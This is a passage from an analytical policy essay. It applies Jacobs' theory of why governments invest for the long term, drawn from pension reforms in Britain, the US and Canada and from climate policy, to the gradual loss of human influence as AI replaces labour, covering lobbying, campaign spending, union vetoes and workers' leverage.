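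The prospect of resistance makes it harder for a government to judge the return on early action. If there were a 50% chance that society would correct the problem anyway, the benefit of 18.4 in the example would fall to 9.2, and the government would refuse to act early even with no risk of repeal. But if the correction came through riots and years of conflict, early action would also prevent those, so the benefit would be larger than the government had assumed.

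### Whether institutions will adapt

A milder objection is that institutions will adjust gradually, as they did to earlier technologies. Industrialisation disrupted working life, but people eventually became richer and gained more political rights. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines left institutions dependent on people. If that is why institutions adapted in people's favour, the earlier successes are no guide to what will happen when the dependence ends.

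Jedlička is also cautious about relying on past successes. He writes that societies have often escaped technological traps, but that this may be survivorship bias, and there is no guarantee they will be as lucky with machines that think better than people do. He adds that some harms become visible only after a technology is deeply entrenched, as with the effect of fossil fuels and combustion engines on the climate. Climate change is a much closer precedent for a slow-onset risk than the power loom, because the Luddites could see at once how the looms affected their wages.

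Existing rules may also work against adaptation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an employer who hires a person has to comply with minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, while an employer who uses AI systems faces few equivalent costs. Companies therefore have a reason to replace workers apart from any difference in quality. Governments could reduce this advantage with ordinary tax and employment law, but whether they will do so in time is much less certain.

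The best argument for adaptation is that countries will not all follow the same path. Jedlička thinks the European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States because of its tradition of workers' rights and social security, while the Chinese state has tighter control over how companies use AI. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming a fairly uniform advance towards a worldwide loss of human influence. They would answer that competition pushes countries towards the same path, since those that limit AI may fall behind.

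If countries adopt AI at different speeds for a while, governments that adopt it slowly could watch what happens to wages, tax revenue and official decision-making elsewhere. They would then have evidence as well as theory, unlike the governments that adopted it first.

### Years or decades

The delay before a policy pays off depends largely on how fast AI improves, and estimates range from a few years to several decades or more. Critch's personal estimate centres on the 2030s, while the experts in the survey that Gruetzemacher cited in 2018 allowed up to a century. The survey deserves less weight because it predates today's AI systems, but researchers still disagree. Jedlička observes that prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic about AI, and that the wider profession is also divided.

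He doubts that the disagreement will go away. Many participants have a financial interest in the answer, and others differ in their training, politics or religious beliefs. This makes Jacobs' second condition harder to meet, because a minister who asks for expert advice on AI can probably find a respected specialist to support either action or delay.

The length of the delay strongly affects the decision. In the table, a policy still costs 10 now and returns 25 later, but the date of the return changes.

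| Years until the benefit arrives | Value if the benefit is certain | Value with a 7% yearly risk of repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.8 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

A government sure of the benefit could justify the policy even if the benefit took about 30 years to arrive. With the risk of repeal, the policy is worthwhile only if the benefit arrives within about nine years. Two ministers with the same patience and the same distrust of their successors could therefore reach opposite decisions if one expected powerful AI in five years and the other in 20.

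If the harm is three years away, the politicians who pay for prevention may still be in office when it starts to work, and few later governments will have had a chance to repeal it. Short-termism would then be a poor explanation for inaction. The main difficulty would be passing a law quickly enough, with little evidence of harm yet to justify it.

If the harm is 30 years away, preventing it has all the difficulties of pension reform, and leaders have good reason to doubt that a policy will last. But they also have time to collect data, try measures on a small scale and learn from countries that adopted AI earlier.

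A government that does not know which case it is in cannot just plan for the average. If it thinks delays of three years and 30 years are equally likely, the benefit, allowing for the risk of repeal, averages 9.7, and the government narrowly refuses. It would then be turning down a policy that had an even chance of being clearly worthwhile. Waiting for better information would help only if the harm were far off, because if the harm were near, the government would run out of time while it waited.

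Some policies would also take effect too late. A sovereign wealth fund that took 20 years to grow large enough would be of little use if people lost their influence in five, whereas a token tax could raise money in its first year.

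## What pension reform shows about organised groups

A government that is safe from voters and expects a policy to be worthwhile may still reject it because the groups it depends on want someone else to pay. Jacobs' third condition addresses this obstacle. In his account, trade unions, employers' federations and pensioners' lobbies often give governments their best reason to plan beyond the next election, but they are also very good at avoiding the costs.

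### Why a group would sooner shift a problem than solve it

Politicians listen to organised groups because these groups can bring out voters, finance campaigns, disrupt the economy and, in some parties, help to choose the leader. Jacobs concludes that because these groups also follow long-term issues, they can make a problem 30 years away matter to a minister who thinks only about the next election.

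A group can consider the future and still be unwilling to pay for it. Jacobs imagines a Group A with a long-term problem, such as employers who face rising pension costs. Group A can put up with the problem, pay now for a solution (policy investment), or get the government to move the later cost onto a Group B (delayed redistribution). To use invented numbers, if the problem will cost Group A 20 in today's money, a solution would cost 8, and lobbying to move the problem onto pensioners would cost 1, Group A will lobby. If the pensioners can block the move, Group A will pay 8 for the solution to avoid losing 20.

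In practice Group A doesn't know beforehand whether lobbying will work. If the solution's price will have risen to 12 by the time lobbying fails, trying to shift the problem first is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above about 42%. The pensioners can therefore deter the attempt without a guaranteed veto, by keeping the chance of success below that level.

Jacobs starts from the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a group that includes a large part of society gains little from redistribution, because its own members bear much of the resulting waste. Jacobs adds the role of political institutions. Where one party controls the cabinet and a disciplined majority in parliament, its allies get what they want and rival groups have nobody to appeal to. Where several bodies can each block a law, a rival group will usually find an ally in one of them.

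Political scientists normally expect veto points to make painful reforms harder, because each one gives the losers another chance to block them. Jacobs agrees in the case of redistribution, which has outright losers. But the people who pay for a policy investment may also gain from it later, so they may choose not to use their veto.

He mostly leaves aside investments that benefit Group A but that Group B pays for, a description that seems to fit much of climate policy. He thinks they are politically rare, because a government would have to charge people who get nothing back and are too weak to resist.

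### Britain, 1986

Britain's state earnings-related pension scheme (SERPS) was less than ten years old in the mid-1980s and due to become expensive. The Institute for Fiscal Studies calculated that the scheme's cost would rise from 2% of earnings in 1991 to 6.2% in 2011 and 10.6% in 2033, with workers and employers each paying half.

Margaret Thatcher's government proposed to abolish the State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS). Nobody who retired after 2010 would receive a SERPS pension, and every worker would have to pay into an employer's scheme or a personal pension instead. Thatcher did not want retired people to be poorer, and expected private savings to replace what the state stopped paying. The plan would have saved £26 billion a year by 2033, at 1985 prices.

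The difficulty was the transition. Once workers' money goes into private accounts, somebody still has to pay for the state pensions people have already earned, so for a while the country pays for both. Much of this extra cost would have fallen on firms that already ran their own pension schemes, whose payroll tax would have risen immediately by 3 percentage points. The transition would have cost the Treasury £1 billion in the first year.

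Thatcher was electorally safe, so voters were not the main obstacle. The government ignored protests from trade unions and welfare groups, but it could not so easily ignore employers, whose main organisation, the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), led the attack on the plan. The Treasury had opposed the plan from the start and lost the argument inside the government, but it won once it had business support.

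The 1986 law kept SERPS but cut its future benefits deeply, though the cuts would not take full effect until 2010. They would roughly halve spending on the scheme by 2033 and spare contributors 4 percentage points of payroll tax. Personal pensions became voluntary. Ministers expected them to cost £750 million or £1 billion over five years (Jacobs gives both figures), with no rise in contributions. This small investment would lower the payroll tax 40 years later by only 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all the rest of the saving would come from paying future pensioners less.

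Jacobs argues that employers could safely refuse the original plan because they knew the cabinet could cut future pensions without anyone's consent. Thatcher's control of the government thus weakened her case for the policy she preferred.

The employers' behaviour fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. On the institute's figures, the employers' half of the cost of SERPS would not have reached 3% of earnings until about 2011. Even if the plan had eliminated that cost immediately, a firm with its own scheme could expect to pay more than it saved for some 20 years. Many firms would reject that deal whether or not pensioners could pay instead. An internal CBI document confirms that the CBI's main objection was the double payment, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

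### The United States, 1977 and 1983

By the mid-1970s, high unemployment and inflation had brought Social Security close to running out of money. It also had a long-term gap, equal to 8 percentage points of payroll tax on average over 75 years, because the population was ageing and a faulty formula was raising pensions too fast. The emergency gave politicians some protection from voters, since letting a popular scheme default would have been worse for them than raising a tax.

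Neither side wanted to pay early. Business groups favoured gradual cuts in future pensions. President Carter wanted employers and high earners to pay more payroll tax, and he and the Democratic leaders in the House wanted to use general tax revenue for the first time. General taxes fall more heavily on business and the well-off than the payroll tax does, so using them would have protected the unions and pensioners' groups that supported the Democrats.

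Employers objected to paying for pensions from the general budget mainly because of what it might lead to. As long as the payroll tax alone paid for pensions, Congress had to raise taxes on workers every time it made pensions more generous. One executive called Carter's idea "a precedent that would be too easy for future Administrations to follow". Conservative Democrats and Republicans on the committees that write tax law agreed, and Carter had little influence over members of his own party. Unions and pensioners' groups had enough allies in Congress to stop the cuts.

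Doing nothing was the worst outcome for everyone. Pensioners might go unpaid, and employers feared that Congress would then rescue the scheme with general revenue, which they had been resisting. That left a steep rise in the payroll tax from 1979, which cost more than 0.4% of GDP a year over the first four years and was the largest peacetime tax increase in American history up to then. Labour and major business groups accepted it, though it was nobody's first choice. Officials projected that the scheme would build up a surplus and need no further tax rise until 2029.

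By 1982 a bad economy had brought the scheme close to insolvency again. President Reagan had already proposed large pension cuts and a later freeze in the payroll tax. Liberals in Congress again asked for money from outside the scheme. Democrats held the House while Republicans held the Senate and the White House, so each side could block the other's proposals.

The 1983 law taxed the pensions of better-off retirees, delayed an inflation adjustment to benefits by six months, brought forward the tax rises scheduled in 1977 and raised contributions for the self-employed. These measures cost people over 0.5% of GDP a year until 1989. About a third of that came from lower benefits, so the tax rises were nearer 0.35%. Business won some delayed redistribution through a retirement age that would rise gradually from 2000. The scheme's trustees projected that it would stay solvent until 2060.

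### Canada and the question of crisis

Jacobs argues that the American funding crisis explains why Congress acted but not why it chose to invest. The Americans were about to run out of money and the British were not, but both American coalitions entered the crisis wanting to shift the cost, and the emergency could have justified future pension cuts just as well as a tax rise.

Canada is a better test, because its pension plan was not about to miss a payment. In the mid-1990s actuaries projected that contributions would have to rise from 5.6% of earnings to 14.2% by 2030. Ontario and Quebec could each effectively veto a federal reform of the plan. Ontario's Conservative government, which was close to business, wanted benefit cuts and a 10% limit on contributions. Quebec's governing party had ties to the unions, rejected most cuts and wanted contributions to rise over time.

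The 1998 reform raised contributions to 9.9% within six years and cut benefits modestly. The extra money would go into a fund so that the rate could stay at 9.9% for decades. The federal Liberals could not blame an emergency for the reform, but their opponents on the right were divided, much as Thatcher's opponents on the left had been.

| Reform | Who could block it | What each side wanted first | Result |
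|---|---|---|---|
| Britain 1986 | Nobody outside the governing party | Thatcher: replace SERPS with private savings. Employers: avoid the early cost | Cuts in later pensions, almost no early cost |
| United States 1977 | President, both houses, tax committees | Business: slow benefit cuts. Carter: general revenue and higher taxes on employers | Payroll tax rises costing over 0.4% of GDP a year |
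| United States 1983 | Republican president and Senate, Democratic House | Reagan: benefit cuts. Unions and liberals: outside revenue | Early tax rises and benefit cuts costing over 0.5% of GDP a year |
| Canada 1998 | Ontario and Quebec | Ontario: benefit cuts. Quebec: higher contributions over time | Contributions up by 4.3 points in six years |

Canada's reform weakens the crisis explanation but does not rule it out. A forecast that contributions would have to more than double alarmed the federal finance department enough to start the reform. But the forecast was for 2030, and if a warning that distant counts as a crisis, then crisis does not distinguish Canada from Britain, which had similar forecasts.

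### How much four reforms can prove

Party ideology explains the results poorly. The American laws of 1977 and 1983 look alike, although a Democrat signed one and a Republican the other. Thatcher, the most ideological of the leaders, first proposed an investment but ended up with something else. The ordinary theory of veto points also explains the results poorly, because it implies that Thatcher should have found it easiest to impose early costs.

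The best evidence for Jacobs's theory is that groups on both sides in the United States and Canada first tried to move the cost elsewhere, then settled for paying early once that had failed. He used memoirs, newspaper reports and interviews with officials to find out what each group asked for before it compromised. He had said beforehand that it would count against his theory if groups wanted to pay early from the start.

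Jacobs' 2011 book covers more decisions, including the founding of the British (1925), American (1935) and Canadian (1965) pension schemes. Its chapter on the American reforms is titled "Investment as last resort". In his German cases, doubts about the future mattered more than veto points.

The comparison is still lopsided. Three of the four reforms come from countries with many veto points, and only one, Britain's, comes from a country with few. If the Treasury would have defeated Thatcher's plan without the employers' help, there is little evidence from countries with few veto points.

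Jacobs also chose episodes in which politicians were electorally safe and a reform passed. That is a sensible way to learn why governments choose one kind of reform over another. But it cannot show how often countries with many veto points pass no reform, which matters for judging whether veto points are good for long-term policy. If nine attempts in ten ended in deadlock and the tenth produced a generous investment, the four cases would look the same.

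Pensions may also be unusually well suited to long-term investment. Workers and employers pay the contributions now and would pay the higher ones later if reform were delayed, so a group that accepts an early cost can expect to get much of the benefit. Jacobs suggests two ways to test his reasoning in other policy areas. Investment should be more common when the people who would otherwise bear the cost have strong organisations. It should also be more common when the harm is physically hard to shift onto others, as with a natural disaster or dirty air, than when it is financial.

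### What became of the surpluses

Jacobs classifies each reform by the effects politicians expected when they passed it, not by its actual effects. In Britain, more people took out personal pensions than ministers had planned for, partly because firms missold them. Economists estimate that the reform generated new saving of about 0.1% of GDP in 1989 and 0.2% a decade later.

The American projections proved too optimistic. The 1977 law was supposed to settle the scheme's finances for 50 years, but the next crisis came within five. The 1983 law has lasted much longer. The latest official projection, in the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), is that the combined reserves of the retirement and disability programmes will run out in 2034, 26 years earlier than forecast in 1983.

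If Social Security's combined trust funds run out in 2034 as projected, incoming revenue would then cover 83% of scheduled benefits, according to InvestmentNews' *Social Security fund depletion date holds at 2034* (2026). The Social Security Trustees expect the retirement fund on its own to be able to pay full pensions only until 2032, and 78% of them afterwards. The programme's funding gap over the next 75 years now equals 4.42% of taxable payroll, the largest in nearly half a century according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026).

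The investment did not fail. The two programmes spent $1,609 billion in 2025 and took in $1,449 billion. The reserves covered the difference, about a tenth of that year's spending, and still held $2,561 billion at the end of the year. People paid more than the scheme needed in the 1980s and 1990s, and that surplus is now sparing younger workers a tax rise, as the 1983 law intended, though for a shorter time than planned.

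Part of the recent decline comes from changes that nobody controls. The trustees now assume that American women will eventually have 1.75 children on average, down from 1.90 a year earlier, and this is the largest reason the gap has grown since the 2025 report. Another part comes from politics. Some of the income tax that retired people pay on their pensions goes to the funds, and a tax law of July 2025 reduced that tax. The 1983 law had introduced the tax for better-off pensioners to help pay for the surplus. Congress reduced the fund's income, though it did not raid the fund as German politicians once did.

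It is also disputed whether the surpluses were ever real savings. The funds hold special government bonds, so they have lent their surplus to the rest of the government. If this encouraged Congress to run larger deficits elsewhere, workers paid more tax while the country as a whole saved little, and today's taxpayers have to find the money to repay the bonds. Jacobs calls this claim contested and sets it aside because keeping an investment going needs a separate explanation from making one. That is reasonable for his theory, but a policy meant to protect people in the distant future is useful only if the protection still exists when they need it. Dispersed power does not guarantee that, and it may even hinder repairs to the policy, because the same vetoes apply to them.

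The next few years should test Jacobs's argument again. As 2032 approaches, members of Congress will again have an emergency to excuse unpopular choices, and opponents will probably have several places to block them. If Jacobs is right, neither side should be able to push the cost onto the other, and both should end up paying something early. A rescue from the general budget, which business fought off in 1977 and 1983, would be evidence against his argument.

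### Climate policy and who holds the veto

Climate change is a harder case for the theory. The political scientist Jared Finnegan, in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, points out that no government can hand the future costs of an unstable climate to one group and spare another. Groups therefore cannot escape through delayed redistribution, as British employers did. On Jacobs' reasoning this ought to make investment easier, but the coal and oil companies that would pay now have no special share in the later benefits, so the fight is mostly over who pays today.

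Finnegan needed a way to compare climate policies that take many forms, from petrol taxes to efficiency rules. He used estimates of the shadow price of energy, meaning what an extra unit of carbon-based energy effectively costs the user once all policies count:

$$Z_E = p_E + \lambda_E$$

Here *p* is the world market price and λ is the amount that government policy adds to it, so a negative λ amounts to a subsidy. Across 18 rich democracies between 1995 and 2009, the average λ was negative in Australia, Canada and the United States. In the other countries it ranged from $13 per ton of oil equivalent in France to $655 in Denmark.

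Countries with proportional elections had higher prices, which Finnegan attributes to electoral safety. Prices were also higher where governments routinely involved employers and unions in making policy, an arrangement political scientists call concertation. The link with concertation held both across countries and within countries over time, though the effect within countries was only about a third as large.

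Consumers paid for most of the difference. The estimated effect of concertation on consumers' costs was about ten times its effect on industry's costs, and the effect on industry could not be distinguished from zero. In Denmark, consumers paid around $1,000 more per unit of energy than producers did. Finnegan interprets this as a bargain in which industry drops its opposition and the government imposes lower costs on it at first.

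Canadian employers agreed to higher contributions because they could not make anyone else pay, whereas Danish manufacturers agreed to a climate policy that mostly charged other people. Mildenberger, another political scientist, stresses the danger of compensation, since regular bargaining may protect the influence of polluting industries and keep policy weak. Finnegan replies that the total cost a policy imposes matters more than industry's share, and that the share can rise later. Sweden, for instance, taxed industry's carbon at a lower rate than households' for years, then made the rates equal in 2018. Finnegan's data stop in 2009, so they cannot show whether this is typical.

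Finnegan's results on veto points do not support Jacobs. Finnegan counted federalism, a strong second chamber and a presidency as constraints on government. Countries with more of these constraints had slightly lower carbon prices overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The negative effect on industry's costs alone was a little clearer, though only by a weak statistical standard. The study covered 18 countries whose constraints did not change over the period, so it provides only thin evidence that veto points do harm and none that they help.

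Canada and the United States both made large pension investments, which Jacobs attributes to their veto points, yet both subsidised carbon on balance under much the same institutions. The difference lay in how much the groups able to block reform stood to lose from inaction. An American employer in 1977 had a lot to lose if Social Security collapsed, so blocking every solution made no sense, whereas a coal company loses little if Congress does nothing about the climate and can use each veto point to prevent action. Jacobs allows for this when he writes that veto points have no effect unless somebody wants to use them.

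The kind of veto also matters. Finnegan distinguishes competitive veto points, where separate bodies such as an American president and Congress can block one another, from cooperative ones, where parties or interest groups must agree within a coalition or committee. He expects cooperative veto points to protect a policy after it has passed, because a new government still needs its opponents' agreement to undo it. Australia, which lacked cooperative arrangements, introduced a carbon price in 2011 and repealed it three years later, after the opposition had won power. The United States let its tax credit for renewable electricity lapse and then revived it six times after 1992.

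Studies outside climate policy mostly agree that sharing power helps governments invest for the long term. Ogami reports that Seidl found more investment in education, research and job training in countries that involve employers and unions in policy. Swedish local politicians see less conflict between investing and winning votes when they think a later government is unlikely to reverse their decisions. Jacques found that party manifestos in rich democracies put more emphasis on investment where institutions share power. A party that expects to keep some influence after an election can accept an early cost with less fear that its successors will cancel the benefit.

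None of these studies tests the central claim of Jacobs' explanation, that groups first tried to push their problems onto others. Power-sharing could instead encourage investment by making promises more believable or compensation easier to arrange. The pension cases are the only close evidence here for his explanation, and they concern groups that would themselves have suffered from delay. It is much less certain that companies that sell AI would suffer from delay.

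## Who would pay for acting on AI, and who can avoid paying

Employers in the pension disputes would have suffered if the schemes had failed, so they had a reason to pay once they could not shift the cost to others. Gradual disempowerment threatens some groups far more than others, and the groups best able to block prevention may be the least threatened. The table applies Jacobs' reasoning to five groups.

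| Group | What prevention would cost it now | What it could lose later | Who could bear that loss instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Sales, through a token tax or limits on use | Public tolerance, and little else | Displaced workers, and taxpayers who support them |
| Firms that adopt AI | Savings on staff | Customers with wages to spend | Workers, and the state through benefits |
| Unions and professions | Pay rises given up in exchange for limits on AI | Jobs, members and the power to strike | New recruits and non-members |
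| Finance ministries | Some growth, and the revenue it brings | The tax base that wages provide | Later governments, through borrowing |
| Consumers | Higher prices and slower services | Wages and political influence, since most also work | Hardly anyone, apart from younger people |

Firms that adopt AI share an interest in customers having wages, but no single firm has much reason to protect those wages. A retailer that replaces 10,000 employees in a country of 30 million workers removes the wages of about 0.03% of the workforce but keeps all the savings.

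Finance ministries seem to have a reason to support early action, because Korinek and Lockwood's formula implies a steep fall in what labour taxes can raise. But they also have to balance this year's budget and want the growth that AI might bring. They do not file lobbying reports, so outsiders mostly have to infer their position. That position could change if most revenue came from AI companies, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because any rule that slowed AI would then cut the ministries' own income.

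### Shifting the cost without a law

In the pension cases, making pensioners pay required a new law, which their allies could block. Employers can replace staff with AI without a new law, so workers bear the loss unless legislators act. Developers can therefore use veto points to stop a token tax, but workers can't use them to stop employers from replacing them.

Leading the Future is an AI industry network of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections. It wants light national regulation. After the November 2026 elections, a spokesman for the network said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

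Lobbying against a law is also cheap. From July to September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, puts their total at $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. That is more than the three reported amounts combined because the companies used different accounting methods. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

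A 1% token tax would cost a developer with $10 billion in annual AI sales $100 million a year. A developer that could not pass this on to its customers would have an obvious reason to lobby against the tax before it was enacted. At its latest quarterly pace, Anthropic would spend about $8.4 million a year on lobbying.

The companies' filings mostly concern other subjects, though. Infobae lists export controls, children's online safety and cybersecurity tests among them. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was meant as much to win government support for the industry as to deter regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

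People can end up paying costs they never agreed to, as with electricity for data centres. Anthropic's filing mentions a federal bill that would make data-centre companies pay power costs that households now bear. A 2025 California bill was originally meant to protect consumers from such costs, but the final law only commissions a report on them. Mithani (2025) writes in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* that the legislature cut the bill back after aggressive lobbying by the Data Center Coalition and other technology groups.

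Groups that expect to lose from AI can lobby too, if their losses are concentrated. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, the Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the main American society of composers and songwriters spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic did. These figures exclude in-house lobbyists and may include work on subjects other than AI. Music companies can also defend their copyrights in court, whereas office workers have no comparable right to their jobs.

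### Campaign money on both sides

Developers do not all want the same thing. In the 2026 congressional elections, money from the AI industry paid for two opposing networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Major backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
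| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit reported the spending and results. Public First Action, part of the Public First effort, had raised $80 million when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and half of that came from Anthropic.

The win rates are poor evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest contest with Public First was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, was running. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. But Leading the Future also lost a further donation of $25 million, which Brockman dropped after protests from OpenAI's employees.

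The networks also avoided contests that most voters would be following. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, a news site, which found that together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Public hostility to AI is one likely reason. The spending did not reliably buy loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

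Developers do not always try to avoid the costs of regulation, and Anthropic supports it. A company may support a rule that applies to everyone because it sincerely fears a disaster, or because it wants its rivals to bear costs that it already accepts. But the two networks mostly disagree about how closely governments should supervise AI, and much less about how far AI should replace people. One candidate whom Public First backed had introduced a bill on nuclear-related risks, and another promised technical standards and regulation of chatbots. Neither proposal would do much to reduce the amount of AI that companies sell.

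### Unions and workplace vetoes

Workers who cannot get a law passed can try to win a veto over their employer's decisions. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea declared that the company could not deploy a single humanoid robot without the union's agreement (The Korea Times, 2026). In July the union began its first strike over the robots, a partial one that stopped some production lines, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026).

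American film and television actors have written a weaker form of consent into their contract. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, represents 160,000 performers, and 91% of voting members approved a four-year deal with the studios in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios* (2026). Producers agreed to use an AI-generated performer only where it adds "significant additional value", and to notify the union and bargain before giving one a role that a human could play. One member who opposed the deal said it normalizes such performers instead of drawing a firm line.

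The contract also protects actors' ability to strike by forbidding studios to replace strikers with digital replicas of them, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026). In Jacobs' terms, the actors were defending their power to block. It is less clear that they accepted a smaller pay rise in return. Their annual rise of 3% is lower than in the 2023 contract, but 3% was usual before then.

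Most American workers have no union to do this for them. Unions represented more than 30% of non-agricultural workers in the 1940s and 1950s, but now represent less than 10% of workers and about 6% in the private sector (White, *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism*, 2026). The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, has turned to state legislatures and collective bargaining because federal action has stalled (Broadband Breakfast, *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'*, 2026).

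In California, unions asked for 90 days' notice before layoffs caused by AI, the Los Angeles Times reported in February (*Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers*, 2026). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September instead requires employers to add details about the automation to layoff notices they already had to send (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Another union-backed law, on human review of decisions to fire or discipline staff, is narrower than a version Newsom vetoed in 2025 as "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The unions won information and some procedural protection, but neither law limits how many workers an employer can replace.

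### Promises of later help

Governments that do not want to limit AI now can promise to look after displaced workers later. Whether this counts as delayed redistribution depends on who pays and when. If AI companies paid into a fund now, the promise would be a policy investment. If future taxpayers are to pay, developers avoid the consequences of public anger over job losses, and the government does not have to raise any money yet.

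Suppose AI displaces a million people ten years from now and the government has promised each of them $20,000 a year. That would cost $20 billion a year. To pay it indefinitely from a fund that earns 4%, the government would need $500 billion by then, or about $340 billion today. A promise without a fund costs nothing in this year's budget, and a later government could cut the payments.

Retraining can also become a promise to deal with the damage afterwards, if a government offers it without giving unions a role in decisions about technology. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, asked the White House to adopt the AFL-CIO's principles on AI, which include both, along with fair notice, according to FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House*. They were asking for workers to have influence as well as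 help.

Taxpayers could also end up covering investors' losses. In October 2026, progressive House members introduced a resolution opposing any bailout of AI companies if the boom collapses. HR NEWS points out that nobody had proposed a bailout, so the resolution is a warning.

### Why cash may not protect influence

Compensation can replace a wage without replacing the influence that came with the job. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could leave people comfortable but without influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If a benefits office replaced its caseworkers with AI but paid them their full salaries for life, they would keep their income but could no longer refuse an unlawful instruction, warn a journalist or go on strike, and the minister would no longer need their cooperation.

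A 2025 essay on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, describes collective bargaining as the basis of an unwritten social contract, in which workers accepted some subordination to managers in return for the right to organise and strike. Cash payments can replace workers' wages but not these rights.

Pensioners have political influence even though most do no paid work and live partly on public money. In 1977, their allies in Congress stopped the benefit cuts that business wanted. People with a secure income also have the time to campaign and the means to boycott a company. But pensioners paid for their benefits during their working lives, and the economy still depends on their children's work. Recipients of a basic income after mass automation might have neither advantage.

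The form of compensation may therefore matter as much as the amount. Voting shares in AI companies would give people some say over what those companies do, though only a small one if millions of people held the shares separately. A fund that voted on their behalf could have more influence, but whoever controlled the fund would decide how to use that influence.

### Whether the power to block erodes

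Governments have reason to listen to workers because workers vote, pay taxes and can stop production. If AI replaces their labour, strikes become less effective and wage taxes matter less to the state. The groups harmed by inaction would then lose the means to block it, and companies and governments would have less reason to pay for prevention. Pensions differ because an ageing population increases the number of voters who would lose from cuts.

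A strike shows how this could happen. Suppose that a plan to use robots would save a car maker $100 million, and that a complete stoppage would cost it $10 million a day. If a fraction *a* of production can continue without the strikers, a 30-day strike costs the company

$$30 \times 10 \times (1-a) \text{ million dollars}$$

If 10% of production can continue without the union's members, the strike costs the company $270 million, so it should give way. If 80% can continue, the strike costs $60 million, so the company should go ahead with its plan. The union can block the plan only while this share is below about two-thirds. The actors' contract keeps the share low by banning digital replicas during a strike, but it ends in 2030.

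The legal scholar Estlund (2023) supports part of this argument in *Losing Leverage*. She prefers the term "labour market power" to "bargaining power" because workers can also benefit by looking for a better job, without negotiating. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of her article, automation has already weakened American workers' ability to win better pay and conditions. General automation would also make it harder to leave for another job, because other employers would need fewer people too.

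Some people in the AI industry agree that job losses would damage democracy. American Compass, a think tank, quotes the head of a leading AI company, who warned that job losses would take away ordinary people's economic leverage, "which breaks democracy". The warning is notable because it goes against the speaker's own interest, but the speaker offered no evidence for the prediction.

The Economic Policy Institute, a research institute that works with unions, argues that workers lost leverage in recent decades because of declining unions, the falling value of the federal minimum wage and changes in economic policy, not because of technology. If it is right, better laws could restore much of that leverage. Its later brief, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026), recommends making it easier for workers to organise. Policy and technology could each explain the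 loss of leverage in different periods. White's figures show that most of the decline in American unions came before generative AI, so the decline alone cannot confirm that AI weakens workers. Nor does it show that workers would keep their leverage if machines could do almost all their work.

The strongest reply is that votes and legal rights do not depend on labour. An unemployed person has the same vote as an engineer, and a court can enforce a contract for either. On the day of the 2026 elections, voters in 43 cities backed restrictions on data centres, according to NDTV Profit. They had this power because data centres need land and local permission, however much work is automated. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters more than the industry's spending.

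Voting still replaces striking better in some cases than in others. Residents could stop a data centre by refusing permission, but stopping employers from replacing staff usually requires a new law and, in the Senate, 60 votes. Many of the residents were also reacting to electricity bills, according to HR NEWS. A gradual loss of influence would not show up on a bill. If companies also used their growing wealth to shape public opinion, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, votes might become less useful even if everyone kept the right to vote.

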